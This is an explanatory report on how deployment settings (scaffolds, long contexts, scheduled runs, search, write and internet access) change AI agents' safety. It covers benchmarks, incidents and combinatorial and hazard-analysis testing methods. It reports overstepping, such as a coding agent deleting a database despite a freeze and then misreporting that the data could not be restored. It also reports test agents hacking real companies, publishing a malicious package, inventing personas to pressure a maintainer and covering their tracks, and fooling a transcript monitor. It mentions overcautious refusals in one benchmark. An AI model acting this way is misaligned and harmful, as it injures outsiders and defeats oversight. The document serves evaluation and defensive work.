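*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could act in simulated email, calendar, document, file storage and workplace chat services. It set 24 tasks in which an agent might do harm, for example by sending confidential figures to an outsider. The models ran in OpenClaw, a framework that works with models from many developers, and in three coding agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

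The researchers could also add guides to the simulated services and a page of rules. Half the rules were about safety, such as ignoring instructions hidden in documents, and half were about getting the work done. The table shows how often runs ended in an unsafe action, for the pairings they tested both with and without the rules.

| Model and scaffold | Guides only | Guides and rules |
|---|---|---|
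| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | 48% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in OpenClaw | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 21% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 9% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 18% | 10% |
| GLM-5 in OpenClaw | 29% | 23% |

For both Flash-Lite and Sonnet, the same page of rules coincided with fewer unsafe actions in one scaffold and more in the other. With only 24 tasks, the uncertainty ranges overlap in every row of the table, so the smaller reversals may be due to chance. But these results give developers no basis for assuming that rules that helped in one scaffold will help in another.

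In one run, a safety rule backfired. Sonnet, in Claude Code, had to update client contracts after a legal email, and a review document said to wait until the clients had been notified. The model noticed that the email told it to check this document, but decided that this was the kind of embedded instruction its rules told it to ignore, and changed all five contracts. Sonnet made this mistake in 3 of 20 runs in Claude Code and none of 20 in OpenClaw. GLM-5, a Zhipu AI model, made it more often in OpenClaw (10 of 15 runs) than in Claude Code (4 of 10). The samples are small and combine runs with and without the guides and rules.

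Flash-Lite's high rate in Gemini CLI may reflect what the scaffold blocks more than what the model tries. Li and colleagues scored completed harm, not attempts. They read the code of both scaffolds and found that OpenClaw blocks commands by default and allows only a short list, whereas Gemini CLI lets commands through if its safety checker fails to start. They attribute the gap in Flash-Lite's rates to this difference, but did not test this by switching the checks on and off. For each of the other three models that ran in both OpenClaw and their own developer's scaffold, the two rates differed by no more than 3 points with guides and rules in place.

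A scaffold can also change how a model interprets the same message. The simulated services displayed a notice that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw because of this notice, but in Codex it saw the notice and continued.

Models again took few unsafe actions when they made little use of tools. Without guides or rules, models in OpenClaw took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of runs but completed only 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. Many gave up within three steps because they never found the tools. With both guides and rules, they completed 39% to 63% of ordinary tasks, and unsafe actions rose to between 7% and 23%.

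Other recent benchmarks also find that a model's safety depends on its scaffold. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 pairings of models and scaffolds and found that the safety ranking of models could change substantially between scaffolds. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), the scaffold affected stronger coding models more than weaker ones, which suggests that results from older models may understate the effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that some attacks that mostly failed against a bare model became much more effective when the model ran inside a research agent. The paper does not establish which parts of the scaffold are responsible.

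### Longer contexts

A longer context can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks that required several tool calls, then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word). In the main experiment, the filler was random tokens placed after the request, and the tools were simulated.

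GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without filler and fewer at 200,000 tokens. The size of that drop is unclear, because the rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to about half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. DeepSeek V3.1's rate changed little until the filler approached the model's context limit.

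Grok's lower refusal rate did not mean that it did more harm, because its score on harmful tasks also fell sharply. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are hard to interpret too, because its score on harmless tasks fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano also refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, so its refusal rate did not rise steadily with context length.

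The type and position of the filler mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano did better with ordinary prose than with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the filler came before the request. An agent's tool results usually accumulate after the request, which is harder for these models, but they are rarely random tokens.

In that study, every harmful request was stated openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond when they have to infer the harmful aim. They tested 15 models on two versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request outright, and the other scattered incomplete pieces of it through a text and ended with a neutral question. They counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim.

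| Average share of safe responses | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim inferred | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the drop came from having to infer the aim, and it appeared before the researchers added any filler. Longer contexts made the drop larger on average. The models could evidently infer the aim, since gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, identified harmless hidden aims at least 95% of the time at every length. It apparently inferred the harmful aims too, but often failed to refuse.

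Individual models again departed from the average. Without filler, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to 91% of the inferred requests and Qwen3-Next 80B, a model from Alibaba, to 44%. At 64,000 tokens, the order reversed: gpt-oss-120b fell to 40% and Qwen rose to 60%. Qwen's gain may come from muddled answers rather than greater care, since an answer that fails to carry out the aim also counts as safe. Still, an evaluator who chose between the two models using short prompts would have picked the one that scored worse on long prompts.

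Longer contexts also made some models worse at handling plainly stated requests. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 100% to 55%, although the average for all 15 models fell only 5 points. If the wholesaler's model reads a month of email, a test on single messages may miss both problems. The model could comply with a request it would have refused in a short chat, or miss a fraud that is visible only when several messages are combined.

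### Running without a user

An agent that runs on a schedule has to decide for itself whether to ask the user about a doubtful step. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied this in agents modeled on OpenClaw. These agents keep their personality, memory and knowledge of the user in text files. A "heartbeat" file lists jobs, such as checking email, that the agent does at regular intervals without waiting for a request.

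The researchers used a language model to search for ordinary-looking settings under which an agent would take a harmful action nobody asked for. They tested 1,590 harmful actions across 473 popular skills, using simulated tools and trying up to 125 settings per action. The search found settings that produced 39.2% of the actions, and at least one harmful action for 75.1% of the skills. A separate model judged 91.8% of the successful settings to be benign.

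Agents running on a schedule were more likely to act harmfully than agents responding to a user, and they seldom asked the user to confirm an action. Of the successful cases, 68.7% involved a change to the heartbeat file. In one, an agent had a recurring job to tidy a company's Slack workspace and a "Digital Hygiene" principle that discouraged it from asking before deleting things, and it deleted messages in bulk. In another, an agent that regularly checked the weather for danger issued alarming warnings without good grounds.

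These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents do harm, because the search looked for failures and stopped when it found one. Some settings were also less benign than their rating suggests. For example, once an agent has been told not to ask before deleting, little else has to go wrong for it to delete too much. The 68.7% is a share of successes, so it doesn't show how much riskier a scheduled run is than one a user starts.

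In runs that a user started, a simulated user could answer questions and grant or deny permission, and an action that the user had approved was not meant to count as a failure. Scheduled runs had no simulated user, so the study can't separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of having nobody to ask. The two usually go together in a real product, so the combined effect is still relevant. An evaluator could separate them by starting the same job from a request and from a schedule, with the same simulated person available both times.

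The search also shows why directly requesting a harmful action is a poor test of unattended use. On a subset of 100 skills, agents carried out only 1.3% of harmful actions when the user requested them outright, while the search found settings in which they carried out 38.2% of the same actions. The search had many more attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator who tested only direct requests would have missed those failures.

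### Several changes at once

A feature such as overnight invoice processing changes the scaffold, the context length and the schedule at once. Measuring each change separately may not be enough, because the settings can interact with each other as well as with the model.

Fu and colleagues varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b did before answering. With no filler, it responded safely to 91% of inferred requests at medium effort and 92% at high effort. A developer who ran only this test would reasonably choose medium effort, which costs less. At 64,000 tokens, the rates were 40% and 63%, so the gap between the two settings grew from 1 percentage point to 23.

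Suppose the wholesaler is considering four scaffolds, three context lengths, and runs that start either on request or on a schedule, which makes 24 possible configurations. Testing the current configuration and then changing one setting at a time would take only seven sets of tests, but it would never combine a long context with a new scaffold or a scheduled run. Evaluators can cover many such combinations with fewer than 24 sets of tests. But when the wholesaler replaces the model, even results from all 24 configurations of the old model may not show which changes will make the new one less safe.

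## Cases in which a new configuration exposed unexpected behavior

The experiments described so far were designed to find changes in behavior. In the cases below, the changes surprised the people running the product or the test, and they appeared after a model began having longer conversations or gained a search tool, write access or an internet connection.

### Long chats and a search tool

When Microsoft released its Bing search chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023, it did not cap the length of a conversation. A week later the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or, if provoked, give answers that did not fit the tone Microsoft had designed. In the best-known session, which lasted about two hours, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

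Microsoft's explanation was that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to pick up the user's tone. The company limited sessions to five turns, then raised the limit to six a few days later. It also wrote that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. But a few testers chatting for two hours about something other than search would probably have found the problem without any new software.

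The limit could work without changing the model. In the notation used earlier, it lowered P(s | c), the frequency of the troublesome situation, but could leave p(m, c, s), the model's response to that situation, unchanged. Each later increase in the limit could therefore bring the behavior back.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with tools for searching the web and the social network X. Within days, users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. xAI confirmed this. By its account, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. The company changed the model's instructions.

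Grok could search for the views of its owner, Elon Musk, only because it had a search tool, though it might have leaned toward those views without one. Users noticed because the product displayed the searches. An evaluator could have caught the behavior by turning search on, asking a few dozen opinion questions and reading the queries. Scoring only the final answers might have missed it, because an answer can agree with Musk even if Grok never looked up his views.

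### Write access to a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin reported that he had ordered a freeze on all changes and that the agent deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

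The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete data. As in the bank experiment, a stated rule did not stop a model that was able to break it. In response, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, which removes that permission.

An evaluator could have tested for this behavior before launch by giving the agent a disposable database, an order to change nothing, and a fault that made starting over look attractive. Counting destructive commands over many runs would also have shown how often the agent issues them, which a single deletion cannot show.

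### Internet access by mistake

Four incidents at Anthropic each began with a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

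An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they placed no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is standard when evaluators measure what a model can do. Anthropic was therefore running a different configuration from the one it thought it was testing.

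In the earliest incident, in January 2026, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to end the task eight times during the run, but the command for doing so did not work. It also explored its surroundings, reached the internet, broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated party and read one person's private information.

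In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name nearly matched a real company's. In four runs, it struggled with the intended target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. Across the four runs, the model extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. It acknowledged in its reasoning each time that the system was real, but carried on, mostly on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise.

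A test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanning about 9,000 other machines and breaking into one company's application. It eventually recognized that the company was real and stopped, although later replays suggest that this was partly luck.

Early in the run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious package to the real PyPI, the public registry for Python software, would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the registry was simulated and published the package, hoping the fictional company would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that screen new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

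Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found the first three incidents within two days. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The search missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which was discovered in August.

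### Why Anthropic's tests had missed it

In two of the four incidents the target had disappeared, and in a third the model had attacked its target for most of the run without finding the flag. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs of being simulated or real with a task that could not be solved within its scope. As with long contexts and reasoning effort, testing each condition separately might not have revealed how the model would behave when they were combined.

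The overall rate was also low, with the first three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But presumably few of those runs combined a dead end with an open connection, so the rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it meets both. When Anthropic later built a simulation around that combination, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, though the simulation was designed to draw out misbehavior.

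In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had been misinformed about the internet. By September, it had concluded that the models also tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% of those results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier reports, but its pre-release tests had not shown that they could be this severe.

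The search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake, which was true in training. This would fit the pattern of behavior that stays dormant because training covered only one kind of setting. However, such excuses became less common as training went on, which makes it less likely that training rewarded them.

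A decision during development may have made matters worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The two versions also differed in another reward, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the exercises. Still, the tests used for the decision did not include the situation in which the missing practice may have mattered most.

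The cyber filters of Anthropic's public model Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents if they had been on. A monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model's claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. It flagged about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. Evaluators who rely on a monitor in a planned configuration therefore need to test it against a model that argues, sincerely or not, that its actions are harmless.

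Evaluators could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside address before each run, and Anthropic believes that closing it would have prevented the incidents. But this check would not have shown how the models behave. Evaluators could learn that only by giving them an exercise that was impossible to complete, on a mock internet that looked partly real. Anthropic has since added this exercise to its pre-release testing.

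Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had also neglected evaluations in its security work, especially those involving outside firms. It now asks outside testers to confirm, before each run, that the environment is sealed and the challenge can be solved. It also wants them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access may turn out to be false.

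### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off so that AISI could measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds how many Mythos 5 runs went out of scope.

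| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

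AISI discovered the out-of-scope behavior on July 28, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation while it ran.

AISI had been giving models internet access in its cyber tests for some time, so this case, unlike the others, did not involve a new affordance. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told to leave outsiders alone. In the notation used earlier, *m* had changed while *c* stayed the same, so the old judgment was about a rate that no longer applied.

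The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no cyber filters. Those conditions made such attacks possible, but the agents stayed within scope in 112 of the 122 runs. Five models never went out of scope, which is weak evidence that they are less prone to do so because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5, in 21% of its runs, would have about a one-in-eight chance of staying within scope in all nine.

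Even the 21% is less reliable than it looks, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Something similar may have happened in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the model came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Unlike runs in a sealed test, which all start from the same state, runs on the live internet can change what later runs find.

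Comparing the two organizations' incidents helps separate possible causes. Anthropic's models had been told falsely that they were offline, which gave them some reason to think that what they saw was simulated. But AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, and Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as simulated, so a false statement about the internet is not necessary for this behavior. Neither organization had told the models which outside systems were off limits, and both sets of runs included tasks that were impossible or seemed so. In a number of AISI's runs, a prompt error led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. But in some of the runs that went wrong, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

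A mock internet with an unrelated project and simulated maintainers might have exposed the behavior without putting anyone at risk. AISI has since built such a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated challenges that test whether a model will attack people who have no part in the exercise. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

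### The cases by switch

| What the model had | Case | How people found out | Test that would probably have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Bing chat, 2023 | Users published their chats | Two-hour chats about topics other than search |
| A search tool | Grok 4, 2025 | Users read the searches on screen | Opinion questions with search on, checking the queries |
| Write access to live data | Replit's coding agent, 2025 | The customer noticed the loss | A disposable database and an order to change nothing |
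| Internet access by mistake | Four Claude models, 2026 | Anthropic searched old transcripts | An impossible task on a partly realistic mock internet |
| Internet access by design | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | A security alert about network traffic | A hard task on a mock internet with unrelated people in it |

These cases show that a configuration can bring out behavior that earlier tests missed. They don't show how often this happens, because launches that go quietly leave no incident report. The number of public cases depends on several things at once:

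reported cases = launches × share that go wrong × share noticed × share published

An outsider can't estimate the failure rate from published cases without knowing how many launches there were. Suppose companies notice half of all failures and publish half of the ones they notice. Ten published cases would then imply about 40 failures, which would be one in ten of 400 launches but one in a thousand of 40,000.

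A launch can also be unsafe without anyone reporting a problem. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed until another company's disclosure prompted a search, and AISI's alert depended on the agent using a conspicuous anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the runs might have finished without anyone looking at them closely.

Searching old records can correct some of this bias, because it also counts the runs in which nothing happened. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

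Such a search finds only the kind of failure it is designed for. A scan that starts with web addresses would miss an agent that paid the wrong supplier through an approved payment tool. Two rows of the table may involve internet access partly because cybersecurity testers keep full transcripts and had a reason to reread them in the summer of 2026. A company whose office agent misfiles documents unnoticed may have no full transcripts and no reason to reread them.

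Hindsight also makes the tests in the table's last column look obvious. Before the launch, an evaluator would have had to pick each one from a long list of equally plausible tests, most of which would have found nothing.

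## Choosing which future configurations to test

There are many plausible tests because each added setting multiplies the number of configurations. Ten features that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, configurations. Each configuration needs many runs because a model's behavior varies from run to run. If a behavior never appears in 300 runs, its true rate is probably below about 1%. Running every configuration 300 times would take 307,200 runs for a single kind of task.

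Evaluators can shorten the list of configurations to test by spreading a few tests evenly over the combinations of settings, or by working out which new features could cause the most harm and testing those first.

### Covering every pair of settings

A covering array is a short list of configurations in which every combination of settings for any two switches appears at least once. Stronger versions do the same for any three switches, or any four. Suppose the wholesaler plans to give its model a payment tool, run it overnight and let it read a month of email. These three switches allow eight configurations, but four are enough to cover every pair:

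| Configuration | Payment tool | Overnight running | Month of email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, but the list leaves out half of the three-way combinations. If the model fails only when it has the payment tool, runs overnight and does not have the month of email, these tests will miss the failure.

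The savings grow with the number of switches. For ten switches, six configurations cover every pair. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe a standard way to build the list. Every switch is on in the first configuration. Each switch is also on in two of the other five, and no two switches get the same two. There are exactly ten ways to choose two configurations out of five, so ten switches, labeled A to J, just fit:

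| Configuration | Switches that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

The list covers every combination of on and off for any two switches. Both are on in configuration 1. Each switch is also on in two of the last five configurations, and no two switches have the same two, so each is on somewhere that the other is off. Between them, they are on in at most four of the last five, so both are off in at least one. Five configurations would not be enough, because they can cover at most four switches.

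Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011) report in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* that, for ten switches, covering all groups of three takes 12 configurations and covering all groups of four takes 24. For groups of six, the smallest list they knew of had 116. At 300 runs per configuration, the six-configuration list that covers all pairs needs 1,800 runs.

The table can always include the planned launch configuration. If some switches will be off at launch, the evaluator swaps "on" and "off" for those switches throughout the table, and the table still covers every pair. The method also works for settings with more than two values. In the earlier example, four scaffolds, three context lengths and two ways of starting a run gave 24 configurations, and 12 of them can cover every pair.

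Some combinations are impossible, such as permission to send payments without a payment tool. Serra and colleagues note that forbidding some pairs makes finding the shortest list NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of switches grows. With ten switches, an evaluator can accept a list slightly longer than the minimum.

### How many settings a failure needs

Testing all pairs of settings is sure to produce the conditions for a failure only if the failure depends on at most two settings, as many failures in ordinary software do. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions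 of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

Testing pairs of settings worked less well on planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it exposed more than 80% of two types of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, suggests testing all combinations of four to six settings. Its page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

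These counts may also be too low, because they come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needs eight conditions will rarely occur, and may be hard to diagnose when it does. The medical-device study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the records didn't show how many conditions were involved.

### Applying the method to models

A model is more likely than a conventional program to fail a test it has already passed. If a configuration produces a failure in 2% of runs, five runs will all pass about 90% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studied prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts. Some of these prompts produced failures on further attempts, and the researchers ranked the prompts using their text and their similarity to other prompts. Retesting the top 10% uncovered 25.4% of the hidden failures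 in a Qwen model and 18.7% in a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. An evaluator might rank configurations in a similar way to decide which to run more times, although the study ranked only prompts.

Some switches hide the effects of others. Suppose switch A in the list of six is the payment tool. The model can pay the wrong firm only in configurations 1, 2 and 3, which are too few to include all four combinations of any other two switches. It is better to leave the payment tool on in every test and cover the other nine switches, which also takes six configurations. A setting that makes the model refuse most tasks, or stop using its tools, causes the same problem.

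Context length can take many values, so the evaluator has to pick a few and assume the model behaves similarly at the lengths in between. That assumption can fail. As described earlier, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose and then fell as the context grew, so testing only the shortest and longest contexts would have missed the peak.

Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Agents often fail this way. For example, Claude models attacked real companies after getting stuck on an exercise. A list of product settings would not include such conditions, but evaluators can add them as extra variables, such as whether the task is possible or whether a tool times out.

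Nobody appears to have compiled reports of language model failures that show how many settings a failure usually needs. The closest evidence is from a search by Nöther and colleagues, which edited an agent's configuration files until the agent took a harmful action. The search produced 8.3% of the harmful actions when it could change only one file and 39.2% when it could change more. Most successes involved two or three files, and none involved more than five. Changing only one file would therefore have missed most of the failures. But the search added changes one file at a time and stopped at the first success, which favors small numbers of files. A single file can also contain several settings, so the number of files can understate the number of settings involved.

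Most published uses of combinatorial testing on AI vary the inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* rearranged the answer options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered images and text given to classifiers, then used the results for inputs with one or two alterations to predict the results for inputs with three or four.

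The simplest such prediction assumes that the alterations act independently. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on blurred images and 80% of the time on darkened ones, it should be right 72% of the time on images that are both. Tests on pairs show whether this assumption holds. Where it doesn't, a statistical model trained on the single and paired results can make the prediction. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer calls to the classifier. That is useful for estimating a classifier's accuracy, but an error of even one percentage point would be ten times the rate of a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs.

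When a configuration fails, the evaluator has to find out why. If the model misbehaves in configuration 3, where A, E, F and G are on, the evaluator can turn these off one at a time in further runs. Each comparison needs enough runs to separate a real change from chance.

### Working back from possible harm

Testers who use a covering array check harmless pairs of settings as thoroughly as dangerous ones. In a hazard analysis, they instead start from the product roadmap, the company's list of planned features, and work out what harm each feature makes possible.

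*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. The analyst lists the people a system affects, what each of them values, and how they could lose it, then finds the system behaviors that could cause those losses and decides which ones matter enough to prevent. In the paper's invented example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with its user's medical appointment, then reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to colleagues.

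Suppose an email assistant can read its user's inbox and draft replies, which the user checks and sends. According to the roadmap, it will soon send replies itself. Only one permission changes, but anything the assistant can read could then leave the company without the user checking it. The assistant could also make promises in the user's name or ask the finance department for a payment. Anyone who can write to the user could try to plant instructions in an email, and the assistant could send the results back to them. The user, the recipients and anyone mentioned in the emails are among those who could lose something.

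*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to sending an email, they suggest these failures:

| What goes wrong | Example | Can the user repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The action doesn't happen | A reply needed by noon stays in drafts | Sometimes, with a late reply |
| The action itself is harmful | A reply tells a client about a colleague's illness | No |
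| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant accepts a contract before the lawyer has commented | Only if the other side agrees |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Reminders keep going to a customer who has already answered | Partly, with an apology |

The last column helps testers decide what to test first. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email to a client fails the last condition as soon as the client reads it. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can later delete the message.

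*Revisable by Design* (2026) is more lenient and treats a sent email as something a correction can make up for. Each view is right about some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo telling a client about a colleague's illness. The evaluator therefore needs to consider an email's content and recipients, as well as which tool sent it.

Ready-made ratings are only a rough guide. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and put 115 in the most severe class. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe. Reversibility also differs from severity, since a typo in a sent message can't be undone but rarely matters.

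The first test for the email assistant should be about disclosure. The evaluator could put a note about a colleague's illness in the same thread as a client's question about a delay, ask the assistant to reply, and count how often the reply reveals the illness. The next tests could cover the contract and an incoming email with hidden instructions. Within each test, the evaluator can keep permission to send switched on and use a covering array to vary the length of the thread, the time pressure, the other tools available and whether the user is there to answer questions.

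Governments have begun to ask for this kind of analysis. In line with Singapore's framework for AI agents, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises companies entering the country to assess, before deploying an agent, its access to sensitive data, its autonomy, and the scope and reversibility of its actions. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers examine a model's affordances as well as its capabilities and propensities.

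Hazard analysis finds only the hazards that analysts think of. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general assistant. Harm can also come from a chain of actions that no single row of a hazard table describes. In the search by Nöther and colleagues, some agents sent a message to the wrong person, then made things worse by sending many follow-up emails. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) tries to cover more hazards by having a language model outline many unsafe sequences of tool calls, with different users and businesses, before turning them into tests. This can lengthen the list of hazards, but it doesn't show how often any of them would occur in use.

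### Testing with more access than planned

An evaluator can also give a model more access than users will get. If the email assistant will launch with permission to write only to colleagues, the evaluator can test it with permission to write to anyone. This gives early evidence of how the model might behave in later launches, when limits tend to be looser. Microsoft, for example, raised its cap on Bing chats within days. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that evaluators estimate what a system is capable of before developers give it very large affordances.

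A clean result is most informative about capabilities. If the model can't carry out a fraud with every tool available, it probably can't do so with fewer. This reasoning holds only if the wider configuration includes everything in the narrower one and the evaluators tried hard to make the model succeed. It can also fail if a long list of tools confuses the model.

A clean result from a test with wider permissions is much weaker evidence about propensities, because a restriction can itself lead to bad behavior. Suppose the user asks the assistant to get a report to an outside accountant. An assistant that can email anyone just sends the report, but one that can email only colleagues may get around the limit by asking one of them to forward it. The test with wider permissions would never show this workaround, because the assistant would not need it. The evaluator should therefore also test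 the planned configuration, using tasks that need slightly more access than it allows.

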